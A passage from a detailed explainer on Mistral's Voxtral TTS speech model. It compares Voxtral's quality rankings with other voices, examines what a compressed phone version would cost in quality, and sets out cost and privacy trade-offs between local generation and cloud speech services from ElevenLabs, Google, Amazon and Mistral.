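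Mistral trained Voxtral to lower its word error rate and used its own transcription model to measure the errors, so this table may slightly understate Voxtral's error rate. The similarity scores are less likely to have this problem, because although Mistral also trained for similarity, the training changed those scores by no more than 0.01.

A third measure, UTMOS, uses a neural network to predict the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating listeners would give on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral found it only weakly related to what listeners preferred. In German, for example, Flash scored higher (3.27 against 3.12), but listeners preferred Voxtral in 72% of the comparisons.

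### An independent ranking

The company Artificial Analysis ranks speech models by blind votes. Voters hear two clips of the same text and must pick one. According to the company's *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, most votes come from a paid panel of native English speakers in the United States and Britain. Artificial Analysis tests each model with up to eight of its maker's own voices and evens out the volume so that a louder clip has no advantage.

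The votes produce an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time. In a mid-2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, Voxtral had 1,070 points, give or take 14. That put it 38th of 92 models, and third among the 15 with open weights. The ratings imply quite different results from Mistral's:

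| Opponent | Elo rating | Voxtral's expected win rate | Mistral's test, emotion inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 1,081 | 48% | 58.3% |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 1,173 | 36% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 1,037 | 55% | 37.1% |

The two tests disagree in both directions, so bias on Mistral's part cannot explain all of the difference. Some of it is probably due to the texts, since six in seven of Mistral's called for an emotion, while Artificial Analysis uses material for customer service, assistants, entertainment and sharing knowledge, including strings of letters and digits. Mistral's test also included a French voice, while the ranking covers only English. Google may also have changed its model between the tests, since the ranking lists a version from December 2025 and Mistral doesn't say which version it tested.

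The ranking's texts are closer to the messages, directions or news that someone might want a phone to read out, while Mistral's are more relevant to fiction and games. Neither test is enough to tell how Voxtral's standard voices compare in its other seven languages.

### Newer cloud voices

Mistral mainly compared Voxtral TTS with ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5, which was released in December 2024, fifteen months before Voxtral. ElevenLabs has since released Eleven v4, which speaks more than 90 languages and accepts directions such as "[laughs]" within the text. Staniszewski and Dabkowski report that listeners preferred v4 to competing models about 75% of the time in blind tests. Those tests were the company's own, but v4 also ranks first in independent voting, with 1,341 points in Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*, a later version of the same ranking. If Voxtral's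 rating has stayed near 1,070, it would win about one in six comparisons with v4.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, from April 2026, had 1,212 points in the mid-2026 ranking, which implies that Voxtral would win about 31% of comparisons with it. *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) introduced two successors on 23 September and called them Google's most expressive audio models so far. Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* gives results from Voice Arena, a separate set of blind tests with its own scale. In English, the two new models scored 1,061 and 1,087, against 986 for ElevenLabs v3. Google's table doesn't include Eleven v4, which came out five days later.

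Amazon's generative Polly voices are much closer to Voxtral, with 1,062 points, as is Chirp 3 HD, another Google voice, with 1,051. The margins of error for both overlap with Voxtral's. Amazon added ten generative voices in 2026, which the rating may not cover. The older voices that Google and Amazon still sell are far behind, with 809 to 902 points. So in English, Voxtral sounds about as good as an ordinary cloud voice of 2024 or 2025 and clearly worse than the best ones of late 2026.

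### What a phone version might lose

Someone who downloads the model can't use some of the features Mistral tested. Voice cloning needs the encoder, which Mistral didn't release. The test with requested emotions also needed it, because it used a separate recording for each emotion. The download has only preset voices, and TrevorJS lists five in English: two casual, two neutral and one cheerful. Mistral's most relevant figures are therefore those where the model inferred the emotion from the text, though even those may come from voices other than these presets.

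A phone version would also have to run at about 4 bits per parameter, perhaps with fewer flow-matching steps. In the only published check on quality, Whisper perfectly transcribed TrevorJS's test sentence about the quick brown fox, even with three steps. But the sentence is so familiar that a transcription model might transcribe it correctly even from poor audio.

Speech models with similar word error rates can sound very different. *TTS-Q* (2026) compared two ways of compressing F5-TTS, another flow-matching model. The word error rates were almost the same, at 2.10% and 2.05%, but the UTMOS scores were 2.21 and 3.46. Even allowing for the weaknesses of UTMOS, a difference that large is probably easy to hear.

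*Same Bit Width, Different Outcomes* (Park, Kim and Park, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on compression. It compressed 13 speech models, not including Voxtral, and measured the change in UTMOS. At 4 bits, Kokoro lost 0.07 points and Supertonic lost 2.8, which is most of the scale. Almost all of Supertonic's loss came from compressing the vocoder, the part that produces the final sound. TrevorJS's port of Voxtral leaves the equivalent part, the codec's decoder, uncompressed, so it should avoid that problem.

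Two of the 13 models, Chatterbox and VoxCPM, are built rather like Voxtral, with a language model followed by a flow-matching network that adds acoustic detail. The table shows how many UTMOS points each lost when Park and colleagues compressed only one of these parts to 4 bits.

| Model | Language model only | Flow-matching part only | Flow-matching part, with a scale for every 128 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
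| Chatterbox | 0.01 | 2.17 | 0.55 |
| VoxCPM | 0.10 or less | 2.73 | 1.26 |

This is a bad sign for the 4-bit port, which also compresses Voxtral's flow-matching transformer. The port may do better because it has a separate scale for every 32 parameters, which follows the original values more closely. Voxtral's transformer is also several times larger than the other two, and larger networks often tolerate compression better. But Park and colleagues warn against guessing. Before testing Chatterbox and VoxCPM, they predicted which part of each would suffer most, and they were wrong both times. In another model, from Kyutai, even a scale for every 32 parameters did not help.

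A developer could protect the sensitive part by storing it at 8 bits. When Park and colleagues did this with Chatterbox, the loss fell to 0.02 points. Doing the same with Voxtral would add only about 0.2 gigabytes to the file, but because the chip reads the flow-matching transformer eight times per frame, the memory bandwidth needed for real-time speech would rise from 43 to about 63 gigabytes a second. That is more than an iPhone 15 Pro has and four fifths of what an iPhone 17 Pro has. Storing it at 16 bits would require about 99 gigabytes a second, more than either phone or the Snapdragon 8 Elite has.

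The alternative is GPTQ, a compression method that runs sample sentences through the model and adjusts the parameters to compensate for the rounding. It doesn't make the file larger. GPTQ reduced the loss from 1.26 points to 0.41 in VoxCPM's flow-matching part, and from 2.98 to 0.08 in the Kyutai model. TrevorJS's port uses plain rounding, so GPTQ may improve it.

Cutting the number of steps is a separate risk, and nobody has measured its effect in combination with 4-bit parameters. Extra steps may not repair a badly compressed model. In the two models where Park and colleagues varied the number of steps, extra steps reduced the word errors added by compression but did not restore the lost naturalness.

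### Voices that already run on phones

Every iPhone and nearly every Android phone comes with voices that work offline. The software company VoicePing measured their performance on older devices. On a 2019 Samsung Galaxy S10, the Android system voice took about 3.5 seconds to generate a minute of speech (an RTF of 0.058). On a 2018 iPad Pro, Apple's system voice used 21 megabytes of memory. VoicePing didn't run a listening test, and the Artificial Analysis ranking doesn't include these voices.

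Apple has since gone much further with Siri Expressive Voices, which also run entirely on the device. They use Apple's largest on-device language model, which activates one billion parameters at a time. The model turns text into codes for the content of the speech, and a smaller network, the detokeniser, turns those codes into sound. Voxtral splits the task in a similar way. The detokeniser takes up 329 megabytes of storage and 21 megabytes of memory, and runs about 16 times faster than real time. Those figures exclude the language model, which does much of the computation.

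In Apple's tests, the new voices had a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.15, compared with 3.87 for the previous on-device system. For conversational speech, they scored 4.24, compared with 3.82. Users can adjust pace and expressiveness with sliders. An iPhone owner with these voices has less reason to install a separate assistant voice that takes up several gigabytes.

Kyutai's Pocket TTS has only about 100 million parameters. In the iPhone test that gave its RTF of 0.128, it loaded in 0.4 seconds and used at most 169 megabytes of memory, according to the Hugging Face page for the Apple version. When a transcription model was run on its reading of a 148-word paragraph, about two words (1.4%) came out wrong. The developer checked that the output matched the original model's but did not have people rate the voice.

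Kokoro, with 82 million parameters, has the best-documented sound of the small models. It scored 1,055 points in the Artificial Analysis ranking, ahead of some paid cloud voices. It is slower than its size suggests. VoicePing measured an RTF of 1.13 on the Galaxy S10 and 0.62 on the old iPad, where it used 833 megabytes. A recent phone should be considerably faster. A compressed 8-bit version was slower on the Galaxy, with an RTF of 2.42, but it was a newer, multilingual release, so the comparison isn't exact. Park and colleagues also found 8-bit Kokoro slightly slower than the original on a Mac.

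Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS is larger. The Echovo app offers it as two 1.9-gigabyte downloads, one of which can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. heise online found that its imitations captured a speaker's melody and quirks quite well but had trouble with accents and dialects.

heise also reported an "RTF of 4.074" for a cloned clip on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, without saying which way round the ratio was. It could mean four seconds of work for each second of speech, or the reverse. Durmus, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *RVQ Position Aware Speculative Decoding for On Device Text to Speech*, provide a way to tell. They ran the smallest Qwen3-TTS on the same phone, and one part of it alone took 384 milliseconds per second of speech. The faster reading of heise's figure would put the whole model at 245 milliseconds. Echovo uses different software and may use a different part of the chip, but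 the slower reading is much more likely. A ten-second clip would then take about 40 seconds.

Better software can make Qwen3-TTS much faster. For every frame, the model predicts 15 codes of acoustic detail, one after another. Durmus and colleagues had it guess several codes ahead and check the guesses in a single run, which cut the time for this step from 384 milliseconds to about 164. On an iPhone 12, the method cut the time by nearly half, from 894 milliseconds, which had left almost no time for the rest of the model. Word errors didn't rise in any of the six languages they tested, and they heard no difference in the voice.

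VoxCPM-0.5B, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, is the phone model most like Voxtral. It also runs a flow-matching network repeatedly for each piece of audio, with guidance. mlboydaisuke's *VoxCPM-0.5B*, a version for Apple devices, has an RTF close to 1.0 on an iPhone and produces its first sound after about 0.9 seconds. The developer compressed the language models to 8 bits but left the flow-matching part at 16 because it is sensitive to compression, which fits what Park and colleagues found. This version has one fixed voice. VoxCPM has about an eighth of Voxtral's parameters and only just keeps up with playback, so Voxtral would need far more efficient software to do the same.

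| Voice | Size | Device | RTF | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android system voice | Not published | Galaxy S10 | 0.058 | None |
| Siri Expressive Voices | 1 billion active parameters | Apple devices | About 0.06, detokeniser only | MOS 4.15 in Apple's test |
| Pocket TTS | About 100 million | iPhone 17 Pro Max | 0.128 | 1.4% word errors in one paragraph |
| Kokoro | 82 million | Galaxy S10 | 1.13 | Elo 1,055 |
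| VoxCPM-0.5B | About 500 million | iPhone | About 1.0 | None for the phone version |
| Qwen3-TTS in Echovo | 1.9 GB download | iPhone 17 Pro Max | Probably 4.07 | Elo 915 for Qwen3-TTS, size not stated |

### What four billion parameters add

The Artificial Analysis ranking is the only test that directly compares Voxtral with models small enough for a phone. Voxtral's 15-point lead over Kokoro means listeners would be expected to choose it about 52% of the time, and the two models' margins of error overlap. The gap was the same in an earlier version of the ranking, where both models scored 11 points higher. Listeners would be expected to choose Voxtral over Qwen3-TTS about 71% of the time.

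A model's size is a poor predictor of how people rate its English voice. Kokoro scored 140 points higher than the much larger Qwen3-TTS. Magpie-Multilingual, with 357 million parameters, scored 1,062, just behind Voxtral, and the 7-billion-parameter version of VibeVoice scored slightly lower than the 1.5-billion version. For plain English on a phone, Voxtral's extra parameters make little difference that listeners notice, and compression could easily erase a 15-point lead.

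Voxtral's strengths lie mostly outside that comparison. Its largest wins over ElevenLabs were in Spanish and Hindi, and it did best at imitating particular people. The downloadable version can't clone a new voice, so on a phone that skill at imitation matters only for the preset voices. Expressive reading is a more realistic benefit, since the presets cover all nine of Voxtral's languages. However, Echovo supports eleven languages, and no published test compares the two in Spanish.

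Artificial Analysis also runs a ranking in which every model imitates the same recorded speakers. It covers all of Voxtral's nine languages except Dutch and Italian. It would be a good place to check Mistral's cloning results, though it wouldn't show how a 4-bit copy sounds.

The other quality scores aren't directly comparable, because they come from different listeners, texts and software. Apple's 4.15 is an average of people's ratings. Kokoro's 4.52, reported by Park and colleagues, and Voxtral's 4.30 for English are predictions made by different versions of the UTMOS program on different sentences. Nobody appears to have compared Voxtral directly with the voices a phone owner would be replacing, which are Siri's new voices, Pocket TTS and the standard Android voice.

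## What does local speech cost next to ElevenLabs, Google and Amazon?

For someone who already owns a suitable phone, listening to Voxtral TTS for half an hour a day would cost a few dollars a year, mostly in battery wear. The same amount of speech would cost about $105 a year from Mistral's cloud service and at least $323 from ElevenLabs, but Google would provide it free. A company that generates speech on its customers' phones avoids per-character charges but has to pay for engineering and a licence. If it has many listeners, it would probably save more by running the model on its own servers.

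### List prices

To compare prices per character by the hour, it helps to know how many characters an hour of speech takes. In the benchmark in the *Voxtral TTS* paper, the server processed 119.14 characters a second at an RTF of 0.103. Each second of speech therefore took

119.14 × 0.103 ≈ 12.3 characters,

or about 44,200 an hour. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses almost the same rate. AWS's *Amazon Polly Pricing* equates a million characters with 23 hours and 8 minutes of speech, or 43,200 characters an hour. ElevenLabs assumes 1,000 characters a minute, so its own estimates per hour are more than a third higher than those below.

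| Service | Price per million characters | Price per hour of speech | Free characters a month | Price as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polly, standard | $4 | $0.18 | 5 million | July 2026 |
| Google WaveNet | $4 | $0.18 | 4 million | November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | Charged by audio length | $0.55 | None | November 2026 |
| Mistral, Voxtral Mini TTS 3 | $13 | $0.57 | None listed | October 2026 |
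| Mistral, Voxtral TTS | $16 | $0.71 | None listed | August 2026 |
| Amazon Polly, neural | $16 | $0.71 | 1 million, first year only | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | Charged by audio length | $0.82 | None | November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | Charged by audio length | $0.91 | None | November 2026 |
| Google Chirp 3 HD | $30 | $1.33 | 1 million | November 2026 |
| Amazon Polly, generative | $30 | $1.33 | 100,000, first year only | July 2026 |
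| ElevenLabs Flash and v4 Turbo | $40 | $1.77 | 20,000 | November 2026 |
| ElevenLabs v4 and v3 | $80 | $3.54 | 10,000 | November 2026 |

The Google prices come from Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing*. Google charges for its Gemini voices by the audio token and counts 25 tokens per second of sound, or 90,000 an hour, so a slow reading costs more than a fast reading of the same text. At $9 per million tokens, an hour of Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS costs $0.81, plus about half a cent for the text. The prices of both Gemini 3.8 voices double on 1 January 2027, to about $1.63 an hour for Flash and $1.09 for Flash-Lite.

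AWS also offers up to $200 in credits to customers who joined after mid-July 2025, which they must spend within a year on Polly or other AWS services.

ElevenLabs sells monthly subscriptions from $6 to $990, but they do not lower the price per character. The $22 plan includes 275,000 characters of v4 and the $990 plan includes 12,375,000. Both work out at $80 per million, the same as the pay-as-you-go price. Only introductory offers, such as half off the first month of the $22 plan, reduce the price.

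Voxtral TTS launched at $16, and a late-August copy of Mistral's *Pricing* lists the same price. Mistral also offers an enterprise service on some of its APIs, which gives customers more control over where it processes their data and costs 75% more than the list price. If that service covers speech, Voxtral Mini TTS 3 would cost $22.75 per million characters, much closer to Google's and Amazon's $30.

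### The bill for one listener and for 100,000

Someone who listens for 30 minutes a day hears 182.5 hours of speech a year, or about 8.1 million characters of text (670,000 a month). The next table shows the yearly cost at list prices, before free allowances, for one such listener and for an app with 100,000 of them. It uses the 2027 prices for the Gemini voices.

| Service | One listener | 100,000 listeners |
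|---|---|---|
| Polly standard or WaveNet | $32 | $3.2 million |
| Voxtral Mini TTS 3 | $105 | $10.5 million |
| Polly neural | $129 | $12.9 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | $199 | $19.9 million |
| Chirp 3 HD or Polly generative | $242 | $24.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | $298 | $29.8 million |
| ElevenLabs Flash or v4 Turbo | $323 | $32.3 million |
| ElevenLabs v4 | $645 | $64.5 million |

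A single listener may not have to pay anything. Google offers a million free characters a month for Chirp 3 HD, which covers all 670,000, and Artificial Analysis ranks that voice about level with Voxtral in English. The listener would need a Google Cloud account with billing enabled and an app that can use it, but setting those up is much less work than getting Voxtral TTS to run on a phone. Local generation therefore saves money only for someone who would otherwise pay for a voice, such as one from ElevenLabs.

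With 100,000 listeners, the free allowance hardly matters. It applies to the developer's whole account, not to each listener, so a year of free Chirp 3 HD speech takes $360 off a bill of $24.2 million. The developer has to recover that cost through subscriptions or advertising. Even at Mistral's $13, each listener costs $8.74 a month, so an app that charged $10 a month would have little left for anything else. A customer this large would normally negotiate a discount, and both Google and ElevenLabs invite large customers to ask for a quote.

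Half an hour a day is heavy use, though. In AWS's example of a conversational app, each user hears 300 replies a month of 100 characters each, or about 42 minutes of speech in total. For 100,000 such users, Mistral's successor model would cost $468,000 a year, compared with $10.5 million at half an hour a day.

The bill also depends on whether people hear the same text. AWS lets customers store Polly's speech and replay it at no extra charge. AWS estimates that a typical news article has 6,500 characters, so an app that published 100 articles a day would need 237 million characters a year. With Polly's generative voices, that would cost about $7,100 however many people listened, plus the cost of delivering the audio. Generating the same article separately on 100,000 phones would make no financial sense. Local generation can save significant money only on text that differs from one user to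 the next, like messages or a chatbot's answers.

### What local generation costs

The user pays for the electricity. At the roughly 4 watts estimated earlier for a phone, a year's 182.5 hours of speech takes 0.73 kilowatt-hours, which costs well under a dollar almost anywhere. Battery wear costs more. That energy equals about 38 full charges of a large phone's battery, so if a replacement costs $100 and lasts for 800 charges, the year's listening uses up about $5 of it. Buying a better phone just to run the model would be a poor investment, since $1,000 would pay for more than nine years of Mistral's API.

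The developer pays for almost everything else. Engineers have to port the model to iPhones and Android phones, test it on many chips and keep it working as the operating systems change. Three engineers at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $600,000 a year. Sending the 2.67-gigabyte file to 100,000 people would cost much less, about $13,000 for 267 terabytes at an assumed 5 cents a gigabyte, but the developer would pay that again whenever the file changed.

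A commercial app would also need a licence from Mistral, because the public one excludes commercial use, and Mistral has not published a price. Whether local generation saves money therefore depends on

yearly saving = s × B − E − F,

where B is the cloud bill, s is the share of listening on phones that can run the model, E is the cost of engineering and delivery, and F is the licence fee. The share matters because everyone else would still need the cloud service.

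Suppose one listener in five has a fast enough phone. An app with 100,000 heavy listeners, which would otherwise pay Mistral $10.5 million, would avoid $2.1 million in charges and spend about $0.6 million on engineering. It would save money overall if the licence cost less than about $1.5 million a year. With the lighter use in AWS's example, it would avoid only $94,000 in charges and would lose money even with a free licence.

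A developer can avoid the licence fee by choosing another model. Bartlett lists two, Qwen3-TTS and Soprano, that are free for commercial use under the Apache 2.0 licence. The smaller version of Qwen3-TTS takes up 2.5 gigabytes before compression. Soprano has 80 million parameters and speaks only English. The voices built into phones don't need a download. Even if Mistral's licence were cheap, Voxtral TTS would have to sound noticeably better than these alternatives to justify the extra cost.

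### A company's own server

A company can also run the downloaded weights on a server it rents or owns. One H200 reached 1,431 characters a second with 32 simultaneous requests. At that rate, the server would process 5.15 million characters an hour, or roughly 117 hours of speech.

Rental prices for an H200 vary a lot. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) gives the company's own price as $4.59 an hour and puts the largest cloud companies at $10.00 to $10.60. In July, Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) listed prices from $3.49 to $6.87. Both companies rent out GPUs, so they have a reason to make their rivals look expensive. Prices were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

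At $4.59 an hour, a fully used H200 generates speech for $4.59 / 5.15 = $0.89 per million characters, or about 4 cents for each hour of speech. Mistral charges more than 14 times as much for its new model. But the rent is the same whether anyone is listening or not, so the cost per character rises quickly when the server has little to do:

| Share of capacity used | Characters an hour | Cost per million |
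|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.15 million | $0.89 |
| 50% | 2.58 million | $1.78 |
| 10% | 515,000 | $8.91 |
| 6.9% | 353,000 | $13.00 |
| 1% | 51,500 | $89 |

A rented H200 breaks even with Mistral's $13 price at about 7% of capacity. Renting one all year costs about $40,200, as much as Mistral would charge for 383 people who each listen for half an hour a day. With fewer listeners, the API is cheaper. At the $10.60 an hour that a large cloud company might charge, the server would need about 885 listeners to break even. Some companies rent out H200s only in groups of eight, which raises the threshold further.

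Serving 100,000 heavy listeners would keep 18 H200s fully busy around the clock and cost $0.72 million a year. But people would mostly listen at the same times, such as on the way to work. If peak demand were four times the average, the company would need 72 H200s and pay $2.9 million to rent them all year. It could return some at night, but Jarvislabs warns that H200s have been hard to get in 2026, so it might not get them back in the morning.

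The next table compares the options for these 100,000 listeners. It again assumes that one in five has a suitable phone, and that a phone version and a set of servers each cost $600,000 a year in engineering. It leaves out Mistral's licence fee, which the company would owe in every case except the first.

| Option | Yearly cost before licence fee |
|---|---|
| Mistral's API for everyone | $10.5 million |
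| Phones where possible, Mistral's API for the rest | $9.0 million |
| Own servers for everyone | $3.5 million |
| Phones where possible, own servers for the rest | $3.5 million |

The company saves most of the money by moving to its own servers. Then moving a fifth of the listening to phones saves about $0.58 million in rent, slightly less than the engineering costs. The phone version would save money overall if many more customers had fast phones or if it took fewer engineers. Until then, a company would need a reason other than cost to choose it, such as offline use or privacy.

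### "A fraction of anything else on the market"

Pierre Stock of Mistral told TechCrunch in March that Voxtral TTS cost "a fraction of anything else on the market". That was roughly true compared with ElevenLabs. Puter's *ElevenLabs API Pricing* (2026) lists June prices of $50 per million characters for Flash and $100 for v3. If ElevenLabs charged the same in March, Mistral's $16 was about a third of the Flash price and a sixth of the v3 price. Both companies have since cut their prices by about a fifth, so the ratios have hardly changed.

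It was not true of "anything else". Polly's neural voices also cost $16, and its standard voices cost a quarter of that, as do Google's WaveNet voices. These older voices do sound worse, so Stock may have meant only voices of similar quality. The closest matches in the English ranking are Chirp 3 HD and Polly's generative voices, and at $30 they cost nearly twice as much as Voxtral TTS. Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, which listeners preferred in Mistral's own tests, costs only 28% more per hour. (These are prices from July and November, and may have been different in March.)

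Stock told VentureBeat that Mistral lets large businesses "scale seamlessly while minimizing the cost". His claim is stronger if he meant the cost of running the model, not Mistral's price for it. A busy server costs 89 cents per million characters, less than even the $4 voices, although the licence fee could change that. On a phone, a private user pays Mistral nothing, but Kokoro, Pocket TTS and the phone's built-in voice are also free.

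## What does local generation keep private?

When a phone generates speech locally, no speech company receives the text, so none can store it, train on it or leak it. The privacy gain depends on which cloud service the user would otherwise use. Google Cloud says it logs none of the text, while ElevenLabs keeps it by default, Amazon may keep it, and Mistral's own API normally keeps it for 30 days. Local generation protects only the text-to-speech step, so if a cloud assistant wrote the text, its provider has already seen it.

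### What a cloud request contains

Suppose a clinic sends a patient the message "Your biopsy result is normal. Dr Martin will call you on Friday." The patient is driving and has the phone read it aloud.

An app that uses a cloud voice service sends the whole message to the speech company's servers, with a key that identifies the paying account. The servers also receive the IP address the request came from. ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists this address among the data the company collects, along with the approximate location it implies, the phone's manufacturer and carrier, and advertising IDs. Many apps pass requests through the developer's own server, which hides the phone's IP address from the speech company, but then both the developer and the speech company receive the message.

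Text-to-speech with a preset voice needs only text, so the request doesn't include the patient's own voice. VentureBeat argued that companies want to keep voice data in-house because recordings capture emotion and identity as well as words. That is a good argument about transcription, where the user's speech is the input.

If the patient wanted to hear messages in her daughter's cloned voice, the app would have to upload a recording of the daughter. Mistral's API can take a recording with each request or save one for reuse. According to Mistral's *Voices*, the account holder can later download a saved sample or delete it with an API command.

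With local generation, the message goes from the phone's storage through the model to the loudspeaker. The phone sends out no text, account details or recording. (The downloadable Voxtral TTS can't clone the daughter's voice anyway.)

### What the cloud services keep

| Service | Keeps the text? | Trains on it? | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Yes, no fixed period | Yes, unless the user opts out; not by default for Enterprise | Selected Enterprise customers |
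| Google Cloud Text-to-Speech | No | No logged text to train on | Standard |
| Amazon Polly | It may, no period given | It may, unless the customer opts out | No such mode listed |
| Mistral's API | 30 days | Free mode: it may, unless the user opts out; paid: default unclear | On request, pay-as-you-go |

ElevenLabs keeps a history of each customer's text and audio. Customers can delete items, but according to ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)*, copies stay in backups for up to 30 days, and debugging and moderation logs may still hold related data. The company keeps data it generates about a person's voice for up to three years after that person's last contact with it. Any customer can opt out of having their data used for training in the account settings, but this affects only data submitted afterwards.

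In Zero Retention Mode, ElevenLabs deletes most of the data as soon as it has returned the audio. It offers the mode mainly to healthcare and banking customers, and the developer has to set "enable_logging" to false in every call. If one part of an app omits the setting, ElevenLabs stores the messages from that part as usual. The mode doesn't cover voice cloning, because the company has to store the clone to use it.

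The patient may not be able to find out which rules apply. ElevenLabs' privacy policy does not cover people who use its voices through another company's app. The developer's contract governs their data instead, and the developer chooses the plan and the settings.

Google's policy is the simplest. Google Cloud's *Data logging*, updated in July 2026, states that Google doesn't log customer text or audio from Cloud Text-to-Speech. Small developers get this without an enterprise plan or a special setting. The statement covers only that service, so developers who use Google's voices through another product should check that product's terms.

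Amazon's documents conflict on whether Polly keeps the text customers submit. The FAQ on AWS's *Amazon Polly* says the company may store text and use it to improve Polly and its other AI products. Customers can opt out through a policy setting for their organisation. But AWS's *Encryption in Transit* says Polly "does not retain the content of text submissions". A clinic would be wise to assume the FAQ is right, since it gives Amazon more freedom. AWS's *Data Protection in Amazon Polly* also warns that anything a customer enters might end up in diagnostic logs. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, American healthcare providers can sign a separate agreement that replaces Polly's usual data terms for patients' information.

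Mistral's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says the company keeps most API inputs and outputs for 30 days to check for abuse, and connection data for a year. Business customers have a separate contract, Mistral's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), which gives the retention period only as "the duration of the Agreement".

Customers can ask Mistral to keep nothing after it returns the audio. Mistral's *Zero data retention* lists speech generation as a supported service, but the customer has to give a legitimate reason and Mistral may refuse. The list doesn't include saved voices. To avoid leaving the daughter's recording with Mistral, an app would therefore have to send the recording with each request.

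It is harder to tell whether Mistral trains on paid API requests. In May 2026, its documentation page *Privacy* ruled out training on any API data. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that Mistral's privacy policy also ruled it out for the paid API until Mistral deleted that sentence on 27 July. A July copy of the help page *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used for training?* still said that customers on Mistral's "Scale" plan were opted out by default. By November, the help page *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?* said only that pay-as-you-go customers could opt out at any time. None of this proves that Mistral trains on paid requests, but a developer should check the opt-out setting.

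The services also differ in where they store data. Mistral stores it in the European Union by default, according to *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?*, although some features temporarily transfer it elsewhere. ElevenLabs stores it in the United States unless an Enterprise customer arranges another region. Amazon stores text in the region the customer selects, but may copy some of it to another region to improve its products unless the customer opts out.

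### Voice and health data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include biometric data used to identify someone and health data.

A recording of an identifiable person is personal data, but under Article 4(14) of the GDPR it becomes biometric data only through "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms the person's unique identification. Article 9 covers biometric data only when the company processes it in order to identify someone. A bank that turns a caller's voice into a voiceprint to check who is calling meets both conditions, while a folder of old voicemails meets neither.

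In 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued draft guidance applying these rules to voice assistants. According to Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Issues Draft Guidance on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021), the draft said companies would ordinarily need consent to identify users by voiceprint, and should store the voiceprint on the user's device instead of a remote server. The board published the final version that July.

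Voice cloning alone probably falls outside Article 9, because the model analyses the daughter's voice to imitate it rather than to identify her. But ElevenLabs sometimes asks users to record themselves to prove that an uploaded voice is theirs, and it acknowledges in its privacy policy that this check may involve biometric data.

The text of the clinic's message matters more than the voice, because a biopsy result is health data whoever reads it out. If the clinic's app sends the message to a cloud voice service, the clinic is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the speech company is its processor, which handles the data on the clinic's behalf. The clinic needs a contract with the processor that meets Article 28, and legal safeguards for any transfer outside the European Economic Area. Mistral's addendum is such a contract, but it lists the special categories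 of data it covers as "None". A clinic should settle with Mistral whether the addendum covers health data before sending test results.

If the phone generates the speech itself, no processor receives the message at this step, so the clinic doesn't need the contract or the transfer safeguards for it. The clinic is still responsible for the message and for the security of its app. If the patient uses a reading app she chose herself, the GDPR doesn't apply to her, because it exempts purely personal activities, but it still applies to any company that processes the message for her.

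### How the message can still get out

Suppose the patient asks a voice assistant, "What did the clinic say?" The assistant usually uses a transcription model to recognise the question, a language model to write the answer, and a speech model to read it aloud. If only the speech model is local, the question goes to a cloud transcriber and the clinic's message goes to a cloud language model. Generating the speech on the phone keeps the answer from a speech company, but the company whose language model wrote the answer can still see it.

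Transcription also sends the patient's voice. According to AWS's *Opting out of using your data for service improvement*, Amazon Transcribe stores voice inputs and uses them to improve the service unless the customer opts out. Google's transcription service does so only if the customer opts in. Mistral may by default train on voice messages that Free, Pro and Student users send to its chat assistant, according to *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?*.

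A simple "read my messages" button avoids both cloud steps, but the app may still leak the text. Developers often collect crash reports and usage logs, which could include the message if the developer is careless. Testing the app in flight mode shows whether it can speak without a server, but the app could still upload a log later. On an iPhone, App Privacy Report lists the internet domains each app has contacted, which is a partial check.

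If the app saves the speech as an audio file, the phone may copy it to the owner's cloud backup. Playing the audio straight from memory avoids this. Local generation doesn't stop a thief who can unlock the phone from reading the original message, or people nearby from hearing it played aloud.

### "We see nothing"

Pierre Stock of Mistral told VentureBeat in March that because the weights are open, Mistral can hand them to a company and help customise them. After that, he said, "We don't see the data. We see nothing."

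The downloaded model weights can't contact Mistral by themselves, although the software that runs them could. Mistral's privacy policy says it collects the usernames and email addresses of people who download its models from Hugging Face, to enforce its licence and to send them news about its models.

Companies that buy Mistral's products and run them on their own machines may still have to share some information with Mistral. Its terms for these customers require quarterly usage reports if the contract limits use, for example by the number of users (Mistral, 2026). Mistral may also compile statistics from usage data and audit a customer once a year, with access to the customer's premises and computer systems. The terms took effect on 25 March, the day before the press coverage of Voxtral TTS. They don't entitle Mistral to a routine copy of the text, but a hospital's lawyers would want to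 know what an auditor could see.

Cloud providers can reply that many companies already get enough protection from contracts, encryption and regional hosting. A hospital that stores its records with a cloud company already relies on such measures for data far more sensitive than a two-sentence message. According to ElevenLabs' *Data residency*, an Enterprise customer can keep processing within the EU by combining EU storage, the API and Zero Retention Mode. Articulate, which makes software for online courses, uses ElevenLabs' voices and requires its AI suppliers to delete customers' content as soon as they have generated the output, according to its *AI Text to Speech with 11 Labs*.

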